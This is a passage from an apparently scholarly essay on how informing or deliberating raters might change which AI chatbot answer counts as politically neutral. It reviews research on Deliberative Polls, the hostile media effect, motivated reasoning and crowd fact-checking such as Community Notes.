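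The rows about whose perspectives a chatbot should use are harder to interpret. Americans became more favourable to all seven proposals, including ones that can conflict, such as relying on the user's local organisations and relying on the country where the chatbot was built. They even became somewhat more favourable to using local organisations regardless of their human rights records. It looks as though they came to accept more kinds of source without settling which should take priority when sources disagree, which a developer would need to know to write a neutral answer.

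Some of the change came from people forming an opinion where they had none before. In the first survey, 19% of Germans answered "don't know" when asked whether chatbots meant for amusement should prefer edgy replies to inoffensive ones. After deliberation, 5% did. The share who agreed rose from 42% to 48%, the share in the middle rose from 17% to 24%, and the share who disagreed barely moved. The average rating hardly changed. The Berkeley study's forced choice would have recorded people who didn't know as taking a side.

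There are reasons for caution about the figures. In the United States, YouGov interviewed 4,082 people, of whom 1,357 were interested in taking part. It then invited 968, and 393 completed the event. Weighting corrected the sample for age, gender and education but not for interest in AI, and about 60% of participants had already used a chatbot. Among Americans, that share rose to 71% by the second survey, so some people may have changed their views because they had tried the technology in the meantime. Meta also has a commercial interest in the subject, although it is unlikely to have arranged the fall in support for using conversations without telling people.

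Later forums discussed AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users, instead of chatbots. Nearly 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey took part in October 2024, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025). They favoured agents adapted to their own culture over standardised ones. Freeman Spogli Institute's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that the share of participants in Turkey who had used AI rose from nearly 70% to 84% between the surveys. The claim that people will feel less lonely with AI lost support at this forum, but a similar claim about chatbots had gained support in all four countries at a forum a year earlier, so discussing AI evidently does not always move opinion in the same direction.

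Five more companies, including Microsoft and Cohere, joined Meta for a forum in November 2025. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) reports that the 503 participants from the United States and India were wary of letting agents handle risky medical or financial tasks. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, they became more open to it if the agent had to get the user's final approval.

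All these forums asked what rules AI should follow. To measure deliberated approval, the organisers would have had to show participants actual AI answers to political questions and ask each side to rate them before and after deliberation.

### Is it the reading or the talking?

Participants in a Deliberative Poll read a briefing, hear experts answer questions and talk with strangers, and they know beforehand that they will do all this. If reading alone produced most of the change in opinion, a researcher could get considered ratings cheaply by attaching a fact sheet to a survey.

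Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues (2010), in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, separated some of these elements in New Haven, Connecticut. Their 133 participants discussed two local issues, an airport expansion and the sharing of tax revenue between towns, with half starting on each. Between the two sessions, everyone had received the same invitation and briefing and had chatted with other participants, but only half had formally discussed each issue. The formal session accounted for most of the change in opinion on revenue sharing, according to J-PAL's *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States*. Its effect was smaller on the airport issue, probably because people had been hearing about the airport for years.

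Fishkin and colleagues cite this experiment, along with a later one by Justin Sandefur and others, as evidence that people who only receive information change their opinions little or not at all. They add that information alone can backfire, making partisans defend their position harder. But Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter looked for such an effect on 52 issues for *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019) and almost never found it.

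Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *When Does Deliberation Begin?* (2003). They followed an Australian citizens' jury, a small panel that spent four days considering the future of a road through the Queensland rainforest. The jurors' attitudes changed more in the first phase, when they visited the site, studied background material and questioned experts, than later, when they debated among themselves. Goodin and Niemeyer concluded that much of deliberation happens in a person's head.

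The two findings can be reconciled, because a few mailed pages give people much less information than two days of studying a road with experts. The formal sessions in New Haven could also have changed opinions through what people learned in them, as well as through argument among neighbours. I would read the New Haven result differently if the briefing had been the only source of facts, but participants in a Deliberative Poll can normally question experts too.

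Researchers also know little about why individuals change their minds. In *The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment* (2012), David Sanders tested five possible mechanisms on a 2009 poll of citizens from across the European Union and found that they explained little of the change.

An extra survey midway through the process would help. South Korea did this in 2017, when a citizens' panel considered whether to finish two nuclear reactors. The panel answered questions before receiving any information, again after presentations and study materials, and again after a three-day session. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce the process with 498 AI agents, each built from a real respondent's first survey. The agents did not match the panel's starting opinions or its later changes, and debating did not consistently bring them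 closer to the real panel than reasoning alone. On this evidence, the simulated respondents that Stray and colleagues suggest cannot yet replace real people in studies of what people would think after a discussion.

### When discussion drives people apart

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long argued that discussion often pushes a group further in the direction it already leans, which he calls the law of group polarisation. As Fishkin and colleagues summarise his reasoning, this happens because members hear more arguments for the side the group favours, and because they compare themselves with the others and adjust their views to fit in.

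David Schkade, Sunstein and Reid Hastie tested this in Colorado and reported the results in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007). They put people from Boulder, a liberal city, and Colorado Springs, a conservative one, into small groups with others from the same city. The groups discussed a climate treaty, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples, and tried to reach a joint decision on each. When participants gave their opinions confidentially afterwards, those from Boulder had become more liberal and those from Colorado Springs more conservative. Opinions within the groups had also become more alike.

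The Dallas weekend differed from this in almost every respect that matters in Sunstein's explanation. The organisers assigned people to groups at random, so most groups contained both Democrats and Republicans. The briefing and expert panels supplied arguments that a group might not have produced itself, and moderators made sure people discussed them. Participants gave their final opinions privately and never had to agree on a decision, so they had less reason to go along with the majority.

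Deliberative Polls assign participants to groups at random, so some groups lean to one side by chance. If Sunstein's law applied, those groups should have moved further that way. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022) checked 2,601 combinations of group and issue from 21 polls and found no strong or regular tendency towards polarisation. If anything, groups moved slightly towards the middle. Their members' views became slightly more alike, and better-off participants did not routinely pull the others towards their own opinions.

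Fishkin co-authored that analysis and the New Haven and Dallas studies, so independent evidence is especially useful. In *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization*, Esterling, Fung and Lee (2019) studied a large randomised experiment and also found that people in small groups persuaded one another without becoming polarised.

None of this refutes the Colorado result, because a group that leans one way by chance still contains more dissenters than one made up entirely of people from Boulder. *Does Enclave Deliberation Polarize Opinions?* (2015) reports a Finnish experiment that comes closer to showing which features matter. Kimmo Grönlund, Kaisa Herne and Maija Setälä sorted people by their views on immigration and had some of them talk only with people who agreed with them, but with a briefing, a moderator and rules for discussion. These groups did not polarise, and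 the ones opposed to immigration became more tolerant of it. Balanced material and good moderation can prevent at least some of the polarisation that Sunstein describes, even when nobody from the other side is present. If a researcher instead had each side discuss an AI answer separately, with no briefing and a joint verdict to agree on, this would repeat the conditions of the Colorado experiment and might well drive the two sides' ratings apart.

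## Would informing raters change which answer counts as neutral?

A person's opinion of a policy can change without changing her opinion of a text about it, or the reverse. After reading the briefing, the supporter of the $15 minimum wage might turn against the policy but still think that the chatbot put both cases fairly. Or she might still support the policy but no longer approve of the reply, because she now knows what it left out. Many Democrats in Dallas stopped supporting the policy, but this doesn't show how they would have rated an answer about it.

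The two opinions are partly linked, because people tend to like texts that agree with them, as the Berkeley ratings showed. A supporter who has become less sure about the $15 minimum wage will probably be less fond of an answer that argues for it and less bothered by the opponents' arguments. Her approval could then change even if the briefing taught her nothing about the quality of the text.

Informing raters may change their ratings without changing which answer wins. If everybody took a tenth off every score, the same answer would still have the maximum equal approval, though that approval would be lower. A different answer can win only if the briefing affects one side more than the other, affects some answers more than others, or moves people from one side to the other.

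### When people rate the answers differently

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose two chatbots answer the question about the minimum wage. Answer 1 is fluent and gives a definite figure for how many jobs small firms would cut. Answer 2 is drier and reports a range of estimates. Supporters and opponents of the $15 minimum each rate both answers on first reading, and again after a balanced briefing.

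| Answer | Supporters, raw | Opponents, raw | Supporters, informed | Opponents, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.65 |

On first reading, answer 1 wins. Answer 2 has no imbalance, but both sides prefer answer 1, so answer 2 isn't on the Pareto frontier. Supporters then learn from the briefing that the firm figure comes from a forecast for a much larger increase, and their approval of answer 1 drops to 0.55. Opponents conclude that answer 1 was right to stress job losses, and their approval of it rises slightly. Each answer now has the higher score on one side, so both are on the frontier, and answer 2 wins because its imbalance is 0.01 and answer 1's is 0.17.

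A much smaller change would have been enough. With every other score at its raw value, answer 2 would have won once supporters' rating of answer 1 fell below 0.62. One step on the Berkeley study's five-point scale is worth 0.25, so this would happen if about a third of supporters lowered their rating by one step. Real answers can be closer together than these two. Conservatives' average approval of PARETO's balanced answers was only 0.04 higher than their approval of Claude's default answers.

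The effect on imbalance depends on how differently the two sides react. If s1 and s2 are an answer's raw scores, and the briefing changes them by d1 and d2, the new imbalance is

|(s1 − s2) + (d1 − d2)|

Equal changes on the two sides cancel out. For answer 1, the raw difference of 0.02 combines with a difference in reaction of −0.19 to give an imbalance of 0.17.

If a briefing lowers one side's approval of every answer by the same amount, the frontier still contains the same answers, but the point of equal approval moves along it towards answers that side prefers. Under the formula, a side therefore gains by becoming harder to please, and it gains just as much if its members have simply come to resent hearing the other case as if they have learned to spot real omissions.

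### When people change sides

The winner can also change when nobody has changed their mind about any answer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that sides A and B have 100 members each, and that 64 people on each side approve of an answer. After a briefing, 20 members of A, 8 of whom approve of the answer, move to B. Side A now has 80 members, of whom 56 (70%) approve, and side B has 120, of whom 72 (60%) approve. The gap in approval between the sides has grown from zero to ten points, although the same 128 people approve of the answer.

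This happens because only 40% of the people who moved approved of the answer, so the average rises in A when they leave and falls in B when they arrive. If 64% of them had approved, neither average would have changed.

Approval can even rise on both sides at once. Suppose 80 members of A and 30 members of B approve of an answer that argues for A's position, and 10 of the 20 people who move from A to B approve of it. Approval then rises from 80% to 88% (70 of 80) in A and from 30% to 33% (40 of 120) in B. Statisticians call this the Will Rogers phenomenon, after a joke that people who left Oklahoma for California raised the average intelligence of both states.

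A researcher could avoid these effects by sorting raters by the position they held before the briefing. Each group would then contain the same people throughout, so any change in its score would come from people who had changed their rating. Similarly, doctors who run clinical trials usually count patients in the group they were first assigned to, even if some later stop taking the drug. Recording positions first, as the Berkeley researchers did, also keeps the answer from influencing who counts as a supporter.

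The drawback is that the "supporters" would include people who now oppose the policy, while maximum equal approval is meant to satisfy those who hold each position. The earlier support of people who changed sides may also have been a non-attitude.

Sorting raters by their position after the briefing fits the idea better, but it changes who is in each group. Those who remain in A are the ones the briefing did not persuade, and they may be more committed than the original group. Each of them also gains influence as A shrinks, because the rule gives the two sides equal weight whatever their size. With 80 people in A and 120 in B, each member of A counts one and a half times as much as each member of B. A's approval could therefore fall after the briefing because its membership changed rather than because people learned something about the answer.

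A researcher should keep the original groups if she wants to know whether information changes people's verdicts on a text, but she needs the groups people belong to afterward to find out which answer would satisfy those who hold each position after thinking about it. She can report both, and separate out the people who moved. In the example, the figures would be 56 of 80 among those who stayed in A, 8 of 20 among those who moved, and 64 of 100 among the original members of B.

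Sorting people by party would mostly avoid the problem, since few people change party in a weekend. But party can be a poor guide to a person's position on an issue. Stray and colleagues found that positions on labour unions and the death penalty, for example, had little to do with the general divide between liberals and conservatives.

### The hostile media effect

None of the surveys of AI answers compared ratings with and without a briefing, so evidence on which way a briefing would shift ratings has to come from related research, much of it on television news.

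In September 1982, Christian militiamen killed civilians in the Sabra and Shatila refugee camps in Beirut, after the Israeli army entered the west of the city. American television discussed how far Israel was responsible. In *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985), Vallone, Ross and Lepper showed 36 minutes of this coverage to 144 Stanford students. Of these students, 68 generally favoured Israel, 27 favoured the Arab side, and 49 were neutral or had mixed feelings.

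| Students' judgement of the coverage | Pro-Israeli | Neutral | Pro-Arab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of Israel (1 = biased against, 5 = fair, 9 = biased in favour) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| Share of references to Israel that were favourable | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| Share of references to Israel that were unfavourable | 57% | 54% | 26% |
| Share of neutral viewers who would become more negative towards Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |

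Each group of partisans thought the same programmes were biased against its own side. They even disagreed about how many of the references to Israel were favourable, although they had all just watched the same tape.

Vallone and colleagues proposed two explanations and found support for both. One is that partisans perceive or remember the content differently, as the counts of favourable references suggest. The other is that they compare the coverage with what they believe to be the truth. If a viewer thinks nearly all the good evidence supports her side, a programme that gives both sides equal time will seem slanted to her even if she counts the minutes correctly. Differences in perception cannot explain the whole effect, because pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students still disagreed about bias when the researchers controlled for how much favourable content each student had perceived.

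A briefing could affect how raters compare an answer with the truth, because it changes what they think the evidence shows. If supporters and opponents of the minimum wage read and believe the same balanced summary, they will judge the chatbot's reply against more similar standards, and their ratings might converge.

On both sides, students who rated their own knowledge of the conflict more highly saw more bias against their side, so the better-informed students did not converge. The correlation was 0.31 among pro-Israeli students and 0.41 among pro-Arab students. Ross later told the Washington Post that partisans want the news to explain the events that led up to an attack and might justify it, so the more they know, the more context they find missing. A 150-word AI answer must leave out nearly all the context, so an informed partisan would notice many omissions.

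The best-informed partisans were the furthest apart in their ratings, but knowledge went with a different reaction among neutral students. Neutral students who knew little tended to agree with the pro-Israeli students that the coverage was biased against Israel. The best-informed ones, who knew about as much as a typical partisan, gave ratings midway between the two partisan groups. A survey like the Berkeley one probably includes many people who have picked a side but don't feel strongly about it, and they may react to a briefing more like the neutral students than like the partisans.

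If so, the effect of a briefing would depend on what share of each side is committed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a briefing lowers committed raters' approval of an answer by 0.20 and raises everyone else's by 0.05. If 30% of one side and 10% of the other are committed, the first side's average falls by 0.025 and the second side's rises by 0.025. An answer that had equal approval now has an imbalance of 0.05, even though committed raters reacted the same way on both sides, as did uncommitted raters.

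The finding about knowledge calls for caution because the students rated their own knowledge, and these ratings correlated strongly (0.74) with how emotionally involved they felt. Perceived bias was more strongly related to knowledge than to involvement, which suggests that knowledge was not merely a sign of strong feeling, but the two are hard to separate. Vallone and colleagues also gave the students a 16-question quiz, which showed the same pattern less clearly and was hard to score because people disputed the facts.

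More importantly, nobody had briefed these students. They had learned about the conflict in their own way, and some belonged to pro-Arab or pro-Israeli student associations, where they had probably heard one side's account more often than the other's. The correlation shows how informed partisans judge news coverage. It does not show that an hour with balanced evidence would lead people to judge coverage the same way as years of collecting evidence for their own side.

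The effect also seems to depend on strong feelings. Before the Beirut study, the same researchers had asked supporters of Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan to rate newspaper and magazine articles after the 1980 election, and found no general tendency to see hostile bias. Few participants felt strongly about either candidate, and most had lost interest in the election. Later research has nevertheless found the effect in many other settings, and Perloff reviews scores of these experiments and surveys in *A Three-Decade Retrospective on the Hostile Media Effect* (2015).

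Stray and colleagues predict that as an AI answer makes a stronger case for one side, the other side will see it as less fair. They don't want developers to respond by weakening the arguments. A briefing could help if it gave people some respect for the opposing arguments before they read the answer. But it could make the answer seem even less fair to readers who take a strong argument as an attack.

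### Do informed people reason more fairly?

People may also read the briefing selectively. Vallone and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Charles Lord, Ross and Lepper gave advocates and opponents of the death penalty the same two studies, which had mixed results on deterrence. Each group accepted the evidence that suited it and looked for flaws in the rest, and the groups ended up further apart. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning because the conclusion people want to reach affects how they treat the evidence.

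The political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge reported a similar pattern in 2006. In a passage quoted by Fishkin and colleagues, they wrote that partisans "counterargue the contrary arguments and uncritically accept supporting arguments". The tendency was strongest among people who knew most about politics. People who know a subject well have more material for arguing against whatever they dislike.

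The law professor Dan Kahan and colleagues found something similar for skill with numbers. They showed Americans a table of invented results about either a skin cream or a ban on carrying guns. People who were good with numbers usually read the skin cream table correctly. When the same figures were about guns, they did much better if the right answer suited their politics, and the gap between the two political camps was widest among the most numerate. Attempts to repeat this result have had mixed success. Critics such as Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand also argue that such experiments cannot easily separate political motives from prior beliefs. Someone who already has reasons to think that gun bans work may sensibly look harder at a table that suggests they don't.

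None of these experiments asked people to rate the fairness of a text, but they give some reason to expect trouble if a researcher simply hands partisans a fact sheet. How much trouble may depend on whether the raters are trying to reach a conclusion they prefer or an accurate one, a distinction made by the psychologist Ziva Kunda. Fishkin and colleagues report her conclusion that people try harder to be accurate when they expect to justify their judgements, when others will see those judgements, or when the judgements will affect somebody's life.

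The organisers in Dallas tried to create such conditions. Participants had to give each other reasons and could send questions to neutral fact-checkers. The briefing did not link proposals to parties or candidates, so that people could consider them on their merits. Someone who rates chatbot answers alone at home does not have to justify her ratings to anyone. The same briefing might therefore move informed and deliberated approval in different directions, if solitary readers use it to find fault with the answer and people in mixed groups use it to understand the other side.

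The results from Dallas give some support to the more hopeful half of this, because the people with the most extreme opinions warmed most to the other party. Democrats who had chosen either end of the scale on 11 or more of the 26 divisive proposals rated Republicans 16 points higher after the weekend, compared with only 3 points higher among Democrats who had done so on none. Republicans showed a similar pattern, with a rise of 24 points among the most extreme, though that group had only ten people. People with extreme opinions had started from very low ratings, which left more room for an increase. Even so, their feelings towards the other party did not harden in the way that research on motivated reasoning might have led one to fear.

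### Where both sides accept a source as fair

Strong partisans did not see hostility in the moderators who ran their discussions, which suggests that they do not see it in everything. Fishkin and colleagues report that over 90% of Democrats, Republicans and independents alike strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group. Republicans had moved a long way towards the Democrats on immigration, a change they could easily have blamed on the moderators.

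A moderator can appear impartial more easily than a chatbot can, though, because she can keep her views to herself, while a text about immigration has to choose some arguments and leave out others. Participants had also spent three days with their moderator and may have felt some loyalty to her. Their ratings of the briefing booklet would better indicate how they would judge an AI answer, but the article reports only their ratings of the moderators. Experts with opposing views had checked the booklet, but people in each party could still have found it slanted.

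In a Q&A document hosted by the Stanford Woods Institute, the organisers of a later Deliberative Poll on climate change address whether participants, particularly Republicans, might see the facts, experts and automated moderation as manipulation and resist it. They reply that information alone can backfire but moderated discussion does the opposite. They rely on the Dallas results, but those don't show how people in each party judged the materials.

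Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* provides more direct evidence on trust in AI. It describes an experiment by Joseph Mernyk and colleagues, who built a voter guide chatbot that drew its answers from Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan reference site on elections. During the 2024 campaign, they tested it on 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. Some used the chatbot, and others used whatever source of election information they preferred. Chatbot users rated it as accurate, trustworthy and unbiased. Compared with the other group, they were more likely to say they would vote, felt less hostile towards the other party, and chose candidates who matched their policy preferences more closely.

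These results are encouraging because people usually feel most partisan during an election campaign. The closer match between preferences and candidates also suggests that users learned something and were not simply reacting to the guide's tone when they rated it well. But people were rating the same guide that had informed them, so their ratings are still close to raw approval. Favourable ratings overall could also hide lower trust among supporters of one party.

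The subject matter may also have affected the ratings. A voter guide mostly reports who is running and what they propose, and it is easier to do that in a way everyone accepts than to answer a loaded question about abortion. The source may also have mattered. *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026), which describes the same experiment, adds that many Americans in a national survey were open to getting voter information from AI but worried about its accuracy and bias. The guide drew on a named nonpartisan source, which may have eased that worry for the people who used it, whether or not they checked what it told them.

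The Stanford team is now working with VoteMate, a nonprofit whose AI assistant answers voters' questions about their own ballots. The researchers plan to test whether the assistant gives people the knowledge they need to vote. In a separate audit, they plan to compare it with leading language models on accuracy and neutrality.

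## How much do crowd ratings depend on what the raters know?

Researchers have already compared informed and uninformed ratings of news articles, but not of AI answers. They asked people on both political sides to judge whether an article was misleading, and had some of them look at evidence first. The raters judged accuracy, not fairness, but the two overlap. A search could uncover a fault such as the misused forecast in the chatbot's reply about the minimum wage, which would count against both the reply's accuracy and its fairness.

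### Checking the news before rating it

Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021), in *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, recruited American workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The workers rated 374 articles, of which 368 stayed online long enough for the analysis. In the no-research condition, they opened an article and rated it from 1 (not misleading at all) to 7 (false or extremely misleading). In the second condition, they had to search for evidence and submit a link to the best they found before rating the article. In the third, they did not search but read up to four of the submitted links, which were the most popular among liberals, moderates, conservatives and workers overall.

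In each condition, 18 liberals, 18 moderates and 18 conservatives rated every article. Four journalists, who also had to search, rated the same articles.

| Measure | No research | Own search | Other people's links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between liberals' and conservatives' average ratings | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| The same, for 109 political articles | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Correlation between one worker and one journalist | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
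| Workers needed to match one journalist | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Workers needed to match two journalists | more than 54 | 8 | 14 |
| Workers needed to match three journalists | more than 54 | 16 | more than 54 |

A group of workers matches one journalist if the group's average rating predicts another journalist's rating as well as one journalist's rating does. This standard is not very high, since two journalists' ratings correlated at only 0.65 on average.

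Both kinds of research brought liberals' and conservatives' ratings closer together and brought the workers' ratings closer to the journalists'. Groups of workers who searched for themselves agreed most with the journalists, while workers who read the same links agreed most with one another. Resnick and colleagues suggest that people who read the same links make the same mistakes, which averaging cannot remove. A balanced briefing could also have this effect, so if it brings the two sides' ratings of an AI answer closer together, the cause may be accurate information or a shared mistake.

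The correlations do not measure whether the two sides' ratings became more equal. If conservatives rated every article exactly one point more misleading than liberals did, the correlation would be perfect, but the constant gap would still be an imbalance under maximum equal approval.

The workers who searched may also have been more careful to begin with. Only 28% of those assigned to search passed the qualification test, compared with 41% in the no-research condition. Everyone had to answer at least two of four questions about politics correctly, so even the no-research group did not include the people who knew least.

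Resnick says that crowds can stand in for journalists, but "only if you ask the crowdworkers to do some searching" first (University of Michigan, *Reviewing evidence improves crowdworkers’ misinformation judgments, reduces partisan bias*, 2023).

### When searching makes false news more convincing

Other researchers have found that searching online can mislead people. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) asked Americans whether popular articles were true and encouraged some participants to search online first. Professional fact-checkers had judged which articles were true and which were false or misleading. The table shows how much searching changed the share of "true" ratings, in percentage points.

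| Experiment | False or misleading articles | True articles |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Some people search and others don't, within 48 hours of publication | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2. The same people rate before and after searching | +7.1 | +2.1 (not significant) |
| 3. As in 2, but three to six months after publication | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4. As in 2, but with articles about COVID-19 | +6.7 | +3.0 (not significant) |
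| 5. Some people search on Google and others don't | +10.7 | +15 |

Searching made people more likely to believe false articles in all five experiments. In the second, 17.6% of those who had correctly called an article false changed their answer to true after searching. Only 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed it changed their answer to false.

Aslett and colleagues blame data voids, subjects on which a search engine has little reliable material to return. Publishers of low-quality news often copy one another's stories, and fact-checks take days or weeks to appear, if they appear at all. Someone who looks up a false story may find several sites repeating it and take this as confirmation.

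The fifth experiment tested this explanation with a browser extension that recorded people's top ten Google results. Among people searching about a false article, 38% saw at least one link to an unreliable news site, compared with 15% of those searching about a true one. Belief in false articles rose among people who got at least 10% of their links from unreliable sites. People who saw only very reliable sites believed the false articles about as often as people who had not searched, so reliable results seem to have prevented the harm without making people better at spotting false news.

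The results also depended on what people typed. Searches that used the headline or web address of a false article returned an unreliable site 77% of the time, compared with 21% for other searches. One false article predicted an "engineered famine". Among searches for "famine", 63% of those that included the word "engineered" returned an unreliable site, and none of the others did. People chose their own search terms, so the link between bad results and false beliefs doesn't prove that the results caused the beliefs, but the evidence fits that explanation well.

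The fact-checkers' verdicts were uncertain, with agreement of 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When Aslett and colleagues kept only the articles whose verdict did not depend on a single fact-checker, the effects were in the same direction, but some were no longer statistically significant.

### Why the findings differ

Resnick and colleagues asked whether a group's average ratings put true and false articles in roughly the same order as a journalist's ratings, whereas Aslett and colleagues asked whether individuals believed the false ones. Searching can increase belief in false articles and still improve the order if it increases belief in true articles even more, as happened in the first and fifth experiments.

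The articles differed too. Most of Resnick's came from a set that Facebook's algorithms had flagged for checking, and many of them were from ordinary news outlets. The rest were popular articles from mainstream and low-quality sites, supplied by the researchers who ran the search experiments. For this second group, liberals' and conservatives' ratings correlated at 0.83 whether or not the workers had searched. Timing probably explains less, since searching still raised belief in false articles months after publication.

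Better information about the article itself helped more reliably. In a companion paper, *Testing the Effect of Information on Discerning the Veracity of News* (2023), Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues showed some people a whole article and others only its headline and opening. Reading the whole article made people 8.9 percentage points more likely to agree with the fact-checkers when the source was hidden, and 5.9 points more likely when it was visible. Seeing the source also helped, making readers of full articles 7 points less likely to believe one from a low-quality site and 4.3 points more likely to believe one from a mainstream outlet.

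General knowledge of politics is a weaker substitute. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen and colleagues, 2021) found that people who knew more about politics agreed more with fact-checkers. But *A Modest Ox* (Sanderson and Tucker, 2021) reports that crowds of ordinary Americans matched the fact-checkers' most common verdict less than 63% of the time, and crowds with high political knowledge did so 64% of the time. A single professional matched it 72.8% of the time. A reader can know how government works without knowing whether a particular story is true, or whether a chatbot has left out the best study on the minimum wage.

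In *Interactive Crowdsourcing to Fact-check Politicians*, participants judged 20 political statements, saw other people's answers, and then revised their own. They became more accurate than a control group only when those answers came from a politically mixed group. This gives some reason to expect deliberated approval to track accuracy better than raw approval, though seeing other people's answers is very different from discussing an issue with them.

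Searching online can also help. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people found misleading videos somewhat less credible after a search. The effect depends on what the search returns, so a researcher who wants informed approval would take a large risk by leaving raters to search on their own. A checked briefing avoids data voids, but any mistakes in it would pass to every rater who reads it.

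### Community Notes

The social network X, formerly Twitter, publishes fact-checks only if people who usually disagree with each other approve of them. Volunteers write short notes about posts they think are misleading, and other volunteers rate whether the notes are helpful. X shows a note to everyone if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it as helpful.

X works out these points of view from the volunteers' past ratings, without asking about their politics. In the version of the algorithm that Wojcik and colleagues described in 2022, the rating that rater *u* gives to note *n* is approximately

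μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is a constant, i_u is how generous the rater is, and f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. If only one side likes a note, the last term accounts for its high ratings. The term i_n measures the approval that viewpoint does not explain, and X publishes the note only if i_n is high enough.

Like maximum equal approval, Community Notes rewards texts that both sides accept. But X can leave a post without a note if the two sides don't agree, whereas a chatbot has to say something. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes, Tow Center Speaks to Contributors* reports that the vast majority of almost two million notes never appeared because raters on different sides did not reach consensus. Some users organised on Telegram to vote published notes out of view. According to The Straits Times' *X Community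 Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026), the company NewsGuard found no note on 93.1% of the false claims it examined about the November 2026 midterms.

Raters of notes can check more of what they read than the people who rated AI answers for the Berkeley study could. A note usually makes one or two claims about a specific post and links to a source the rater can open. Note raters are also volunteers, who can skip subjects they know nothing about. An AI answer covers a whole debate, and its most serious fault may be an omission.

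X's algorithm counts a rating whether or not the rater opened the source the note cites. Raters find notes more helpful if they cite unbiased sources, according to *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks*. Some raters may have read the source, while others may only have recognised a name they trust. Raters may also value notes for reasons other than correcting errors. Meta replaced its American fact-checking partners with a similar system, and Mantzarlis (2026) found in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks* that its volunteers behaved differently from professionals during the midterms.

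Notes approved by raters from both sides can still flag one party more often than the other. *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* found that, from January 2023 to June 2024, notes that won approval across viewpoints marked Republicans' posts as misleading much more often than Democrats'. The authors conclude that Republicans shared more misleading posts. Part of the difference may come from which posts volunteers chose to write about, but raters from both sides still had to find the notes helpful.

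AI now writes many of the notes. Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker* lists a report that eight bots write half of them, and DiResta's *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026) adds that X itself runs the six that dominate. *Community-driven API and AI writer design for openly scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) explains that human raters still decide which notes appear, and that their attention is the scarce resource. The number of active raters had hardly grown in two years, according to ISD's *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025). X therefore already uses approval from opposing sides to select AI-written text, and if the supply of notes keeps growing, its raters will have less time to check each one.

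### Do committed partisans judge accuracy worse?

The people with the most time to rate content tend to have strong political views, but Martel, Allen and colleagues (2024) found in *Harnessing Partisan Motives to Combat Misinformation* that partisanship mostly did not make raters careless about the truth.

Researchers showed 2,380 Americans a page of 80 headlines and asked them to flag the ones they thought were false or misleading, with a written reason for each. They scored people's political motivation by combining dislike of the other party, extremity on the issues and political knowledge. The more motivated half flagged about twice as many headlines, and 77% of their flags were on false headlines, compared with 61.5% for the less motivated half. The more motivated half were also more biased, since more of their flags went to headlines that favoured the other party.

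Knowledge is part of this measure of motivation, so it could explain some of the extra accuracy. But Martel and colleagues found similar results when they analysed extremity and dislike of the other party separately.

They then examined the first six months of Community Notes, in 2021. The more politically extreme volunteers contributed twice as many flags as the less extreme ones, and professional fact-checkers agreed with about 79% of the flags from each group. A later version, *Political motives help rather than hinder crowdsourced fact-checking* (2025), reports that politically motivated users also provide high-quality ratings of other people's notes.

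These results partly support Stray's expectation that raters will reject bad arguments for either side. In the survey, where everyone saw the same headlines, people flagged false headlines that favoured their party almost as readily as false ones that didn't. On Twitter, where volunteers chose what to flag, 67% of flags were on false posts that favoured the other side and 12% on false posts that favoured their own. Assigning answers to raters may therefore produce more criticism of their own side's errors than relying on volunteers.

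The survey results are less reassuring about effort, since 31% of participants flagged nothing even though they were being paid. All of these people were also looking for false statements, whereas the students who watched the Beirut coverage were judging its balance. Among those students, the ones who said they knew most saw the most hostility to their side. Partisans may be good at finding errors in a text and still disagree about whether it treats them fairly.

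### Would the same person give the same rating again?

A rating can also be a poor target because the rater would give a different one tomorrow. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, raise this problem for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that human raters prefer. A model trained on unstable ratings could learn the chance effects of how somebody asked the question.

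In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave nearly random answers when interviewers repeated a political question months later. He concluded that they had no real opinion on the question, and called their answers "non-attitudes". Psychologists later found that people often construct a preference on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. Such a preference reveals something about the person, but different wording or a different day may bring up other considerations.

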